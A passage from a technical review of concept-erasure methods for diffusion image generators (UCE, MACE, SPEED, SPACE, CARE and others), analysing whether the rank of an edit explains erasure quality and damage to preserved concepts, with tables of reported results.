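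But P cannot have a rank above r₁, which was 2. Regardless of how many target directions the formula includes, the module maps an embedding of, say, 640 numbers onto a plane and discards everything else, including any target directions outside that plane. Raising r₂ only reduces how much of the target's variation enters the two remaining coordinates. The change to the embedding is (P − I)x + b, and P − I has a rank of at least 640 − 2 = 638. So although the "low rank" in GLoCE's name describes what the module keeps, its edit to a detected embedding has nearly full rank.

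The third rank, r₃, belongs to the gate, which opens when

‖Vᵀ(x − β)‖²

exceeds a threshold. Here β is the mean embedding for "a celebrity", and V holds the r₃ main directions in which the target differs from it. Lee and colleagues set the threshold using similar celebrities whom the edit should preserve. Recognition of the erased celebrities rose from 1.17% with one direction to 5.50% with four and 14.83% with 16. According to Lee and colleagues, the additional directions respond to the preserved celebrities as well, which makes the two groups harder to separate. A different tolerance in the threshold might recover some of the loss. In any case, this sweep concerns how to recognise Elon Musk among other celebrities, which may take fewer directions than drawing him.

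The choice of destination had a far larger effect than r₁ or r₂. Recognition stayed between 1.16% and 2.33% throughout both sweeps, but rose to 9.67% when the destination was "a person" instead of a few dissimilar celebrities.

### A sweep on a broad concept

The concepts in these sweeps were mostly names of particular people, characters or objects. Violence is a better candidate for a concept that needs several directions. Gong and colleagues grouped prompts about violence into five clusters and compared their initial gradients, which show how training would first change the weights to make each prompt safe. The average cosine similarity between these gradients was 0.21 within a cluster and 0.06 between clusters, compared with 0.24 and 0.12 for sexual content. If different violent prompts need nearly orthogonal changes, one fixed direction is unlikely to work for all of them. However, even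 prompts in the same cluster had quite different gradients, and initial gradients may not predict the finished edit well.

Gaussian Core LoRA inserts a small matrix C between the two LoRA matrices:

ΔW(z) = g(z) B C(z) A, with C(z) = I + ηR(z)

where z describes the prompt and g(z) is a gate. R(z) depends on how well the prompt fits each cluster. Its rank is at most r_c, the quantity in the sweep, while the rank of the whole edit is at most 8 in every run. The method also normalises R(z) to a fixed size, so raising r_c does not simply make this part of the edit larger.

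As r_c rose from 2 to 4 and then 6, the share of images from violent prompts that a classifier labeled unsafe fell from 8.3% to 6.4% and then 5.5%. FID on COCO worsened from 20.9 to 21.7 and then 23.2. This is the only sweep in which extra capacity steadily improved erasure, and it tested the broadest concept.

The evidence is suggestive at best. Each setting produced 400 images, so the fall from 8.3% to 5.5% is a difference of about 11 images. If the images were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 1.8 percentage points. Gong and colleagues also trained every version from the same random seed, so the variation between training runs is unknown. A higher r_c may also just make the edit more aggressive. With r_c at 6, a tighter gate gave 6.8% unsafe images and an FID of 21.7, close to the result for r_c = 4.

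Adapting the edit to the prompt seems to have helped more than raising r_c. With a standard LoRA, presumably also of rank 8, 15.3% of the images for violence and 4.8% of those for sexual content were still unsafe, compared with 5.5% and 0% with the full method. So a concept may need several directions across all its prompts, even if each prompt needs only a few.

### What a plateau can hide

A rank-2 limit allows every edit that a rank-1 limit allows, so raising the limit cannot increase the lowest achievable training loss. If a trained edit does worse at a higher rank, the cause must be the optimisation, chance, or a difference between the training loss and the test score.

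A plateau means that adding more directions brought no measurable benefit under one training recipe and one set of tests. The concept may need only one direction, but it is also possible that the extra directions could not help under that recipe, or that the tests were too easy to reveal a benefit.

Training time is one example. *SPARE* (Mola, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) combines a LoRA with a mask that selects which weights may change. It reports no rank sweep and uses rank 4 in its main experiments. One experiment erased "gas pump" by turning it into other objects. The table shows how often a classifier still recognised a gas pump.

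| Destination concept | After 100 steps | After 250 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 80% | 6% | 0% |
| Church | 92% | 14% | 0% |
| Golf ball | 100% | 90% | 8% |
| Chain saw | 92% | 74% | 42% |

Suppose a rank sweep trained edits to turn gas pumps into golf balls, and higher ranks learned faster. After 250 steps, the gas pump concept would seem to need many directions, but after 500 steps every rank might perform about equally well. The difference would come from the length of training, since the concept's dimension is the same in both cases.

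SPARE's mask also shows that a reported rank may not be the rank of the edit. Its change to a layer is (BA) ⊙ M, where M contains zeros and ones and ⊙ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. A mask that keeps only the diagonal, for example, turns the rank-1 matrix of ones into the full-rank identity matrix. Masking a rank-4 LoRA can therefore produce an edit of much higher rank. Mola and colleagues compared a mask that kept half of the weights with no mask, and erasure hardly changed (100% against 98.4% for styles, and 95.2% against 94.8% for objects). The masked edits had fewer free entries but possibly many more directions, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of either.

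The learning rate and the factor α/r can also produce a false trend. Since B starts at zero, one step of ordinary gradient descent gives a LoRA edit of

ΔW = −λ(α/r)² G AᵀA

A has r random rows, so AᵀA grows on average in proportion to r. With α fixed, the first step shrinks as 1/r, and a high-rank edit may look ineffective because it has barely changed the weights. With α/r fixed, the first step grows in proportion to r, and a high-rank edit may look better because it has changed the weights more. Mola and colleagues use Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter, so the first step is roughly constant for a fixed α but still grows with r for a fixed α/r. They set α = 8, so α/r is 2 at rank 4 and would be 0.5 at rank 16.

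The choice of layers also matters, because a rank-1 edit to 32 projections can make changes that a rank-1 edit to one projection cannot. Work on language models shows how the effects of layers and rank can be confused. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) trained rank-16 adapters on Korean text and measured how much the model forgot. Forgetting was 0.12 nats, a unit of prediction loss, when the output layer stayed frozen, and 2.82 nats when it could change. A study that compared only the adapter with the frozen output layer to full training might have attributed all of the difference to the low rank. The rank limit did contribute, though. In another model, freezing the output layer without using an adapter left 5.13 nats of forgetting, compared with 0.06 with the adapter.

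In closed-form edits, rank tends to rise with the number of prompts that define the target, so an experiment can easily vary both at once. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) found that adding more of these prompts strengthened an edit based on text embeddings but harmed the retained concepts. Each extra prompt adds information about the target and also allows the edit to use another direction.

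Easy tests are probably the most common reason for a plateau. Tu and colleagues tested each erased concept with the template "a photo of the" followed by its name. One name in one template gives almost the same embedding every time, and it follows from the algebra of closed-form edits that a rank-1 change can redirect a single embedding. Also, if accuracy on the erased concept is already near 5% at rank 1, higher ranks can't lower it much further.

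Higher ranks did help in two sweeps on language models. In *LUNE* (2025), which trains LoRAs on negative examples to make a model forget information, most of the improvement came between ranks 2 and 16. *Recover-to-Forget* (2025), which uses LoRA to approximate the update that a full model would need, got most of its benefit by ranks 8 to 12. These gains may have occurred because facts are harder to remove than the name of a cartoon character. But larger effective steps at higher ranks could also have produced them, so the gains need the same checks as the plateaus in image models.

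### A sweep that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would erase a cartoon character, an artist's style and a broad concept such as violence at ranks 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and once with no rank limit. The layers, training prompts, destination and losses would stay the same, and no gate or hypernetwork would change the edit between prompts. The researchers would tune the learning rate separately for each rank, train until the loss stopped falling, and repeat each run with several seeds.

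They would then vary the strength of each finished edit and compare how well the edits erase the concept when they do equal damage to closely related concepts. Otherwise, they could mistake a stronger edit for one with more useful directions. The test prompts would have to include synonyms, descriptions that never name the concept, and embeddings found by a search, because erasure tested only on the concept's name is almost certain to plateau as the rank increases.

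The experiment also needs a control case where the required rank is known. One could erase eight unrelated objects at once, mapping each to a different destination, with the pairs chosen so that the eight required changes to a projection's output are linearly independent. An exact edit to that projection then needs rank 8. If the scores were still flat from rank 1 upwards, the test would be too crude to detect dimensions, and a plateau for Mickey would be weak evidence about the concept's dimensionality.

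Finally, singular value decomposition writes a trained rank-16 edit as

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σ₁₆u₁₆v₁₆ᵀ

with the largest terms first. Keeping only the first k terms gives the closest matrix of rank k. If the first term alone erased the concept as well as all 16 did, the other 15 were unnecessary for that task. If it did so where an edit trained at rank 1 had failed, the failure was one of training and not of capacity. A poor result for the shortened edit would be harder to interpret, because the closest matrix is not always the one that erases best. But suppose that edits for violence kept improving up to rank 8 on the harder prompts, at equal damage and across seeds, while those for Mickey levelled off at rank 1. That would be good evidence that violence needs more directions than Mickey does.

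## Erasing many concepts at once

A company that releases an image generator may want to remove hundreds of artists or celebrities from it. Each new name usually adds at least one direction to the edit. If each concept had its own small subspace, the same matrix could hold many edits without them interfering until the directions ran out. Text embeddings in Stable Diffusion v1.4 have 768 dimensions, but closed-form edits to this model have failed after anywhere from about ten to several hundred concepts, so the number of available directions cannot fully explain the limit.

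### UCE from one artist to a thousand

In the UCE paper, Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some and put the rest in the preserved set. They then generated images from COCO captions.

| Artists erased | Artists preserved | CLIP score | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 31.32 | – | 14.49 |
| 1 | 999 | 31.35 | 0.05 | 14.37 |
| 5 | 995 | 31.25 | 0.08 | 14.30 |
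| 10 | 990 | 31.48 | 0.13 | 15.56 |
| 50 | 950 | 31.22 | 0.22 | 15.10 |
| 100 | 900 | 30.08 | 0.30 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 500 | 21.06 | 0.44 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 16.79 | 0.47 | 85.48 |

The CLIP score and FID hardly change with up to 100 artists erased, but are far worse at 500. LPIPS rises from the start, so individual images change long before the other two metrics get noticeably worse. The table measures only this damage, not how completely each artist was erased.

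The bound on the edit's rank grows with the number of erased artists, but the preserved set shrinks at the same time. The formula for UCE shows why this matters. If all the artists have equal weight, the matrix M is the same in every row of the table, because moving an artist from one list to the other leaves the sum unchanged. For any token embedding x, let wᵢ = cᵢᵀM⁻¹x, where cᵢ is the embedding of artist i. If the artists' embeddings span the whole space and the coordinate axes have little weight, then x is approximately Σ wᵢcᵢ. Even "kitchen" is, to the edited layer, a weighted mixture of artists. With a as the embedding of the destination "art", the layer's new output is

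Wx ≈ W_old (Σ_{i∈P} wᵢcᵢ + Σ_{i∈E} wᵢa)

UCE thus replaces each erased artist in the mixture with "art". Replacing one of 1,000 artists barely changes the output for "kitchen", but replacing half of them changes it a lot. Once all 1,000 are replaced, every word maps to some multiple of W_old a, the output for "art". The edited matrix then has a rank of about 1, although the edit itself has nearly the highest rank possible. The axes make the real edit less extreme, but a CLIP score of 16.79 suggests the prompts had lost most of their influence.

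Algebraically, UCE's edit redirects ordinary words along with the artists' names, which is enough to explain why image quality falls when many artists are erased. Gandikota and colleagues instead propose that a model needs a critical mass of artists to generate images well.

They also ran a test that varied only the preserved set. They erased ten artists, so the rank bound stayed at 10, and measured the change in 100 artists who were neither erased nor preserved. The interference almost vanished once the preserved set reached about 500 artists. But the preserved set was also 500 in the table row where 500 erasures raised the FID to 72.40, so a set large enough for ten erasures is evidently too small for 500.

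### Two results for 100 artists

Lu and colleagues also erased 100 artists with UCE, to compare it with MACE, and got an FID of 77.72 instead of 15.09. Both groups used 30,000 COCO captions and got almost the same score for the original model, so the difference is unlikely to come from how they measured FID.

The preserved sets differed greatly in size. Gandikota and colleagues preserved 900 artists. Lu and colleagues had a retention group of 100 artists, and they say that UCE preserved only 100 in their matching test on celebrities. Assuming the same for artists, the results compare as follows.

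| Test of UCE | Erased | Preserved | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and colleagues | 100 | 900 | 30.08 | 15.09 |
| Gandikota and colleagues | 500 | 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 |
| Lu and colleagues | 100 | 100 | 19.17 | 77.72 |

When as many artists were preserved as erased, erasing 100 did about as much damage as erasing 500, even though the rank bound was five times as high at 500. With the bound fixed at 100, there was almost no damage to FID when 900 artists were preserved instead of 100. The preserved set therefore seems to account for most of the disagreement, but this isn't proven, because the two groups erased different artists and nobody has rerun Lu and colleagues' list with 900 artists preserved.

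Their other scores suggest the same thing. UCE lowered the CLIP score for the retained artists by 3.2 points, from 28.90 to 25.70, but lowered it for COCO captions by 12.2 points. Its list of concepts to preserve probably included the artists but not the captions. MACE preserves embeddings taken from COCO captions as well as the retained artists. It scored 28.58 on those artists and 29.51 on the captions, with an FID of 12.71. Part of its advantage on COCO surely comes from preserving the caption embeddings.

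ESD-x, which has no rank limit, failed in the opposite way. It removed artists' styles almost indiscriminately but still produced good pictures of everyday scenes. Its CLIP score was 20.89 for the erased artists and 21.21 for the retained ones, while it left the FID at 15.19.

UCE has more difficulty with celebrities than with artists. *SPEED* repeated Lu and colleagues' celebrity test with 10, 50 and 100 people erased. The table shows how often a face detector recognised the person named in the prompt. For the original model, that rate was at least 90% for the celebrities chosen for erasure and 89.66% for the others.

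| Celebrities erased | UCE, erased | UCE, others | MACE, erased | MACE, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20% | 71.19% | 1.62% | 87.73% |
| 50 | 0.00% | 31.94% | 3.41% | 84.31% |
| 100 | 0.00% | 20.92% | 4.80% | 80.20% |

Erasing even ten celebrities with UCE lowered the CLIP score on COCO captions from 26.53 to 24.07. Erasing ten artists did no such harm in Gandikota and colleagues' table. When they erased all ten Imagenette classes together, accuracy on those classes fell to 4.0%, but the CLIP score fell only to 31.02. If UCE edits one embedding per name, the rank bound is 10 in all three cases, so it can't explain the difference. The preserved set can't fully explain it either if the object test, like the single-object tests, named no concepts to preserve. The choice of destination and the weight on the coordinate axes may matter, but no one has varied them one at a time.

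*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that UCE "totally fails" when erasing 25 objects. That test was harder in one respect, because a third of the 75 concepts checked for damage were closely related to the erased ones.

### Fusing one LoRA per concept

MACE trains a separate rank-1 LoRA for each concept and then combines them. Lu and colleagues chose this over training a single edit on all the concepts because training on them one after another tends to overwrite earlier training, and training on them together makes them interfere with each other.

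The simplest way to combine LoRAs is a weighted sum,

W′ + Σᵢ ωᵢbᵢdᵢᵀ, with Σᵢ ωᵢ = 1

where W′ is the projection after MACE's first stage and bᵢdᵢᵀ is the LoRA for concept i, with dᵢ reading and bᵢ writing. The trouble is that LoRA i, like any rank-1 edit, also changes the output for other concepts. MACE therefore uses each LoRA only to calculate what the output should be for its own concept. It then looks for a single matrix W* that reproduces all of those outputs, by minimising

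Σᵢ Σ_{e∈Tᵢ} ‖W*e − (W′ + bᵢdᵢᵀ)e‖² + λ Σ_p ‖W*p − Wp‖²

Here Tᵢ holds the embeddings for concept i, the p's are the embeddings to preserve and W is the original projection. This is UCE's objective with the LoRAs supplying the targets, so it too has a closed-form solution. The LoRAs' contribution to the solution is

Σᵢ bᵢ(M⁻¹Eᵢdᵢ)ᵀ

where Eᵢ is the sum of eeᵀ over Tᵢ, and M adds up all the Eᵢ and λ times the sum of ppᵀ. Each LoRA keeps its writing direction, while its reading direction turns away from the other concepts. For 100 celebrities, this part of the edit has a rank of at most 100, exactly as in the weighted sum.

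Lu and colleagues tested the components by erasing 100 celebrities. "Focused sampling" means training the LoRAs mostly on noise levels between 200 and 400 out of 1,000.

| Version | Erased celebrities recognised | Retained celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.48% | 93.88% |
| First stage only, no LoRAs | 67.79% | 85.05% |
| LoRAs, weighted sum | 0.08% | 32.16% |
| LoRAs, closed-form fusion | 18.70% | 61.78% |
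| LoRAs, closed-form fusion, focused sampling | 4.31% | 84.56% |

All three versions with LoRAs use rank 1 per celebrity. Fusion nearly doubled the recognition of retained celebrities but made erasure somewhat worse. Focused sampling, which changes the noise levels used in training but not the rank of the edit, then improved both, raising recognition of retained celebrities by 23 points. The weighted sum was not tested with focused sampling, so its poor result may come partly from how its LoRAs were trained.

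The weighted sum's result is odd. If the weights add up to 1 and are equal, each of the 100 LoRAs acts at 1% of its strength, and one would expect most celebrities to survive. Instead nearly all of them disappeared, along with most of the people who should have stayed. One possible reason is that the LoRAs have a large component in common, such as a general response to famous names. Averaging would leave that component at full strength while shrinking whatever distinguishes Adam Driver from Amy Adams. (If the sum in practice used the LoRAs at full strength, the common component would be 100 times too strong, with much the same result.)

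Lu and colleagues don't report how similar their LoRAs are, but there is evidence of a shared component in a different kind of model. *FADE* (2026) erases concepts from a video generator, training a separate module for each. Its 16 modules share a template that accounts for about 78% of the energy of their updates, meaning the sum of squared entries. If the modules are equally large and their remaining parts are orthogonal, adding all 16 multiplies the template's energy by 256 but the remainder's by only 16. The sum would have a high nominal rank, but the template would account for about 98% of its energy.

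After removing the template, *FADE* measured the smallest angle between the subspaces of each pair of modules. The median was 70°, compared with 89° for random subspaces of the same rank. The angle between Picasso and Dalí was 52°. Different concepts therefore get partly distinct directions, but the largest part of each update seems to serve suppression in general rather than any one concept. Measuring a concept's dimensionality by the rank of its erasing edit would attribute both parts to the concept.

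Training time also mattered in MACE. With only the value projections trained, 50 steps left 0.77% of the erased celebrities and 38.65% of the retained ones recognisable, compared with 14.46% of the erased and 81.70% of the retained after three steps. The LoRAs again had rank 1 both times, so longer training made the edit more destructive without changing its rank.

MACE's performance still declines as the list of concepts grows, and Lu and colleagues warn that this could prevent it from erasing thousands of concepts. The decline is hard to attribute to rank because they also changed other settings, such as raising the weight on the retained celebrities from 0.8 for one erasure to 8 for ten and 20 for 100. SuPLoRA erased 30 celebrities through one shared rank-1 adapter, so a longer list does not always need a higher rank.

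Interference also affects other trained erasers. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) erased between 5 and 20 objects and found that, as the number grew, existing methods removed them less completely and attacks recovered them more often. Its own method adjusts the training gradients of different concepts where they conflict, and its results worsened far more slowly. Erasing 20 objects with this method took 6.7 minutes on Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 6.0 minutes for one.

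### Closed-form edits on newer generators

The UCE and MACE results above come from Stable Diffusion v1.4. Researchers are still developing closed-form editing for long lists of concepts, for instance in *Forget Many, Forget Right* (2026), but it is less clear that the older formulas work on newer models.

In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) tested UCE on four image generators. Two are diffusion models from 2024, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. The other two, Infinity-2B and Infinity-8B, are autoregressive, meaning they build an image by predicting one set of discrete tokens after another. In all four, UCE redirected the concept's tokens to an empty token.

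Kumar and colleagues report the share of images in which a classifier no longer finds the erased concept. That figure can be misleading, because the classifier often fails to find the requested style even in the original model's images. The table therefore gives the share of images in which the classifier finds the concept, before and after the edit.

| Generator | Erased style, before → after | Erased object, before → after | Other objects, before → after erasing one |
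|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 62.1% → 38.2% | 94.3% → 15.6% | 94.3% → 82.2% |
| Flux | 31.8% → 32.6% | 95.3% → 12.6% | 95.3% → 82.3% |
| Infinity-2B | 38.8% → 31.4% | 95.6% → 27.5% | 95.6% → 69.3% |
| Infinity-8B | 63.2% → 23.3% | 96.4% → 24.7% | 96.4% → 69.4% |

On Flux, UCE had no measurable effect on styles. It removed objects fairly well from all four models but lowered accuracy on other objects by 12 to 27 points, whereas erasing a single object from Stable Diffusion v1.4 had not lowered the average accuracy on the others. Image quality also fell, with a score trained to predict human preferences dropping from 8.63 to 6.19 on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

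A change in architecture probably explains some of this. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, every cross-attention layer receives the same text embeddings, so it is clear which vectors to redirect. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux update the text embeddings at every layer, mixing in information from the image, so a reading direction computed from the original embedding may miss the concept in later layers. But UCE did the most damage to other objects in Infinity, which keeps its text embeddings fixed. The preserved set may again be partly responsible, since Kumar and colleagues filled it with a sample of unrelated tokens and don't give its size.

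Their own method, BLOCK, removed more than UCE in seven of the eight comparisons (all but objects on Stable Diffusion 3.5) and kept accuracy on other objects between 84.5% and 96.6%. It replaces a layer between the text encoder and the image generator with a wider one that represents each token by 32 active features. To erase a concept, it rewrites the output vectors of the features active for that concept so that together they reproduce the output for an empty token. Because it rewrites up to 32 columns of a matrix for each token, its edit can have a much higher rank than a one-token UCE edit and still do less damage.

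Kumar and colleagues also erased up to ten styles or objects from each model, either together or one after another. UCE did worse when it erased them one after another, and its scores fell sharply as the list grew. Ten successive edits have the same bound on their total rank as one joint edit with the same targets, but each successive edit can disturb the earlier ones, whereas the joint calculation includes all ten targets in M. The order makes no difference with BLOCK because each erasure rewrites its own set of features. BLOCK's combined score for removal and preservation stayed above 70% for ten objects on every model.

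Training a separate module for each concept also worked well in *FADE*'s video generator. As the number of erased Imagenette classes increased from one to ten, accuracy on the erased classes rose only from 3.1% to 4.9%, and the Fréchet Video Distance, the video counterpart of FID, rose from 151.2 to 158.8.

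## Protecting other concepts from the edit

UCE did less damage in mass erasure when its preserved set was larger, but it only penalises changes to the concepts in that set. Null-space editing prevents those changes altogether. Because it leaves the bound on the edit's rank unchanged, it is a fairly direct test of how much the damage depends on which input directions the edit acts on.

### Editing in the null space

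Put the embeddings to preserve side by side as the columns of a matrix C. Their keys and values can't change if

ΔW C = 0

which means that every direction the edit reads is orthogonal to every preserved embedding. Those orthogonal directions make up the null space. Let N be the projection onto it. N removes from a vector everything that a combination of preserved embeddings could account for, so Np = 0 for each preserved embedding p. For a target c with the destination c*, the smallest edit that moves the target all the way is

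ΔW = W_old(c* − c)(Nc)ᵀ / ‖Nc‖²

This edit has rank 1, like UCE's edit of one embedding. It reads the direction Nc, the part of the target orthogonal to the preserved embeddings. In the earlier two-dimensional example, where p = (0.6, 0.8), the formula gives the reading direction (1, −0.75). UCE gave the same direction when the coordinate axes had almost no weight. The two methods give different results when the axes have more weight, or when the target lies in the span of the preserved embeddings. In the second case, UCE slightly damages both the edit and the preserved concepts, while the null-space method can't make an edit because Nc is zero.

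*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* states the guarantee as a theorem: if ΔW C = 0, the layer's output stays the same for every preserved embedding and every weighted sum of them. By a companion theorem, UCE must move a preserved concept further the more that concept overlaps with the target, where the overlap takes the other listed embeddings into account. This follows from the edit having a single reading direction.

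*SPEED*, which applies null-space editing to long lists of concepts, gives a proof that UCE's error on the preserved set can never be zero. The proof fails for targets that are orthogonal to the whole preserved set, where UCE causes no error, but real text embeddings are unlikely to meet this condition. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) argues more broadly that geometry limits how well any edit that adds a correction, as UCE does, can erase some concepts and preserve others.

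### When the null space runs out

The null space has 768 − rank(C) dimensions in Stable Diffusion v1.4, so each linearly independent embedding on the list removes one dimension. To erase an artist, *SPEED* starts from a list of 1,734 styles. If their embeddings span all 768 dimensions, only an edit of zero leaves them all unchanged.

The edit causes problems well before that point, because its size grows in proportion to 1/‖Nc‖. Suppose the target has length 1 and the preserved set accounts for 99% of its squared length, so Nc has length 0.1. An unlisted neighbour with a component of only 0.05 along Nc's direction then moves half as far as the target does. If the target were orthogonal to the preserved set, the same neighbour would move only 5% as far as the target. A long list can therefore protect the concepts on it while increasing the damage to unlisted ones, even though the edit's rank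 stays at 1.

SPEED limits the size of the edit with a penalty. For a single target, before any further constraints, the output then moves only a fraction

‖Nc‖² / (1 + ‖Nc‖²)

of the way to its destination, so a small Nc means incomplete erasure. SPEED also treats directions as part of the null space when the preserved set barely uses them (a singular value below 0.1 for single concepts). This gives the edit more room but lets some preserved outputs change.

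SPEED addresses this mainly by shortening the list of concepts to preserve. It first computes an edit with no preservation term, measures how far that edit would move each concept on the list, and drops the concepts that would move less than average. When there is only one target, this amounts to ranking the concepts by the square of their dot product with the target. SPEED then adds copies of the remaining embeddings, shifted slightly in the directions that least change the projection matrix's output, so that the copies keep roughly the same meaning. Finally, it requires the outputs for the start-of-prompt marker and the empty prompt to stay exactly the same, since every generation uses them.

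*SPEED* tested these steps by erasing Van Gogh. The first null-space row is for the objective from AlphaEdit, a method for editing facts in language models. The third column is the average change in Picasso, Monet, Gauguin and Caravaggio.

| Edit | CLIP score for Van Gogh (28.75 unedited) | FID, other artists | FID, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 28.10 | 44.5 | 19.63 |
| Null space, full list | 27.20 | 50.4 | 26.33 |
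| With fixed marker and empty prompt | 27.20 | 48.2 | 24.95 |
| With shortened list as well | 26.68 | 38.0 | 20.57 |
| With altered copies as well (full SPEED) | 26.29 | 29.4 | 20.36 |

With the full list, the null-space constraint did more damage than UCE but also removed more of Van Gogh. Shortening the list improved both erasure and preservation. SPEED combines a concept's tokens into one embedding, so all four null-space edits have a rank of at most 1 per matrix. Even so, the damage to other artists fell by 42% from the first of these edits to the last.

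As a stricter filter shortened the list, erasure kept improving, but the damage to other artists eventually rose again because too few concepts were protected. Ten altered copies per concept worked better than one, but 20 used up too much of the null space.

The choice of matrices to edit mattered about as much as the list. SPEED edits only the value projections. Editing the keys too hardly changed Van Gogh's score (26.24 against 26.29), but it raised the average FID for the other artists from 29.4 to 42.0. Rank per matrix can't explain this difference either.

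When erasing 100 celebrities, SPEED left 5.87% of them recognisable and kept recognition of 100 others at 85.54%. UCE's edit has the same rank bound of 100 if it uses one embedding per name, but it kept recognition of the others at only 20.92%. Those 100 others were also the list SPEED was set to preserve, so this result is weak evidence about celebrities outside that list. The CLIP score on COCO captions, which weren't on the list, is better evidence of wider preservation, and it fell only from 26.53 to 26.22.

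Good preservation can also hide weak erasure. Novello and Tonello ran SPEED on SDXL and found that a classifier still recognised Van Gogh's style in 92% of images, down from 100% before the edit, while recognition of Picasso's style stayed at 100%. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, the prompt-searching attack used against MACE recovered nudity from SPEED's standard edit in 75% of cases, compared with 80% for UCE. Adding edits against such prompts lowered SPEED's rate to 45%.

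### The two projections

*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* adds a projection that chooses the destination. The user names some safe concepts, whose embeddings form the columns of a matrix S, and the method takes the point in their span closest to the target:

c* = S(SᵀS)⁺Sᵀc

where ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse, which works even if the safe embeddings are linearly dependent. A destination closer to the target generally requires a smaller edit. The second projection is the null-space constraint from the formula above. For a long preserved list, the method can protect only the k main directions of C. Each preserved output then changes by at most the size of the edit times the largest singular value it left out, which puts a number on the risk of a cut-off like SPEED's.

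The ablation of the first projection covers one object, a church, on Flux. With "factory" as the only safe concept, a classifier still recognised a church in 12% of images. With both "tower" and "factory", the figure fell to 3%, and the average loss for other objects fell from 0.3 to 0.1 points. Both edits used the same null-space constraint, so the better destination alone improved erasure here. The main experiments don't test this step, because they give each target a single fixed destination.

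For the second projection, the paper treats its comparison with UCE as the ablation. The table averages ten objects, each erased separately.

| Model and method | Erased object recognised | Loss of accuracy on other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, UCE | 7.8% | 6.7 points |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, Double Projections | 0.8% | 2.4 points |
| Flux, UCE | 23.9% | 2.2 points |
| Flux, Double Projections | 1.0% | 0.6 points |

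The comparison isn't clean, because UCE edits only the last token of a name. After UCE turned "ball" into "sphere", the model evidently read "golf ball" as "golf sphere" and still drew recognisable golf balls 56% of the time. A fairer test let UCE edit every token of "cassette player". Recognition of cassette players fell from 12% to 2%, equal to Double Projections, and the loss on other objects fell from 20.8 to 16.2 points. Double Projections lost 3.3. (The paper's text attributes UCE's improved erasure to golf balls, but the figures match its results for cassette players.)

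That test covers only one object, but it shows that damage depends on more than the edit's rank. Editing more tokens raised the bound on UCE's rank and reduced the damage. Adding the null-space constraint reduced the damage much further without raising the bound.

Double Projections still lost 2.4 points on Stable Diffusion v1.4, even though its theorem guarantees exact preservation. The theorem covers only the embeddings on the preserved list, and the text encoder mixes position and context into each word, so real prompts rarely produce those exact embeddings. On Flux, the edits changed an embedding layer that comes before this mixing, and both Double Projections and UCE did less damage. Images of the other objects still changed a little, with an average LPIPS of 0.058 for Double Projections and 0.118 for UCE. Other words in the prompts might account for some of this change, if the preserved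 list didn't include them.

### Few weights or few directions

An edit can be small in the number of weights it changes, in the number of directions it acts on, or in overall size. Novello and Tonello's method for SDXL, called SPACE, shows how easily one can confuse these. It minimises UCE's objective plus a penalty,

λ Σ |wᵢⱼ|

where the wᵢⱼ are the entries of the finished matrix W. After up to 1,000 rounds of updates, 80–90% of the key and value weights are zero.

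However, the penalty applies to W, not to the change ΔW. A weight that ends at zero has changed by its entire original value, so SPACE has changed at least 80–90% of the weights unless many were already zero. When SPACE erases Van Gogh, the file holding the edited matrices shrinks from 630 to 188 megabytes, but the edit itself is dense, and nothing limits its rank. Novello and Tonello note that UCE tends to spread tiny changes over the whole matrix. Its edit for one name is therefore also dense, but it has rank 1.

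More zeros strengthened the erasure but also increased side effects. On Juggernaut-XL, a fine-tuned version of SDXL, raising λ from 0.025 to 0.04 reduced the number of test images with nudity from 48 to 19, compared with 78 for the unedited model and 55 for UCE. Over the same range, the Kernel Inception Distance (a metric related to FID) on harmless prompts rose from 0.004 to 0.011.

Two equally sparse matrices can still damage other concepts by very different amounts, as can two rank-1 edits. When SPACE erased Van Gogh while trying to preserve Monet and Dalí, the share of zeros levelled off early. Stopping at that point left Monet's and Dalí's styles badly damaged, but further rounds repaired them with about as many weights at zero.

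SPACE also harms Picasso more than classifier accuracy alone suggests. In the main test, CLIP scores fell by 3.8 points for Van Gogh, 6.2 for Picasso and 1.8 for Monet. If the preservation list in that test also included Monet but not Picasso, that may explain why Picasso's score fell more than Monet's.

Novello and Tonello found that sparsity helped most with styles and nudity, whereas UCE could often erase objects and celebrities without it. They suggest that styles are harder to erase because they affect the whole picture and combine many qualities, such as colour temperature and brushwork. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure dimension, because it varied how many weights were zero and not how many directions the edit could use.

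### How much protection a target can survive

Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, tested what happens as protection increases gradually. Their method, CARE, leaves the weights alone and edits the value vectors in cross-attention while the model generates an image. Let t be the value vector recorded for the target, and let the rows of B be the value vectors of M concepts to retain, which they call anchors. CARE computes

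d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹ t

and replaces each value vector v with

v − δ (dᵀv / ‖d‖²) d

where δ is a gate that opens when v resembles t. The shrinkage parameter γ controls the protection. If γ is very large, d points along t, and CARE becomes AdaVD, an earlier method that removes the whole target direction. As γ approaches zero, d turns towards the part of t that is orthogonal to all the anchors, and the edit becomes a null-space edit on values. Without the gate, and with one d for all token positions, CARE would be equivalent to the weight edit −ddᵀW/‖d‖², which has rank 1 whatever γ is.

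Upman and colleagues erased Bruce Lee from the model and checked how much the edit damaged its images of Tom Cruise. They then erased Melania Trump and checked images of Anne Hathaway. In their main tests, the unedited model scored 30.77 for Lee and 29.80 for Trump.

| γ | CLIP score, Bruce Lee | CLIP score, Melania Trump | FID, Tom Cruise | FID, Anne Hathaway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 29.99 | 29.46 | 4.09 | 4.21 |
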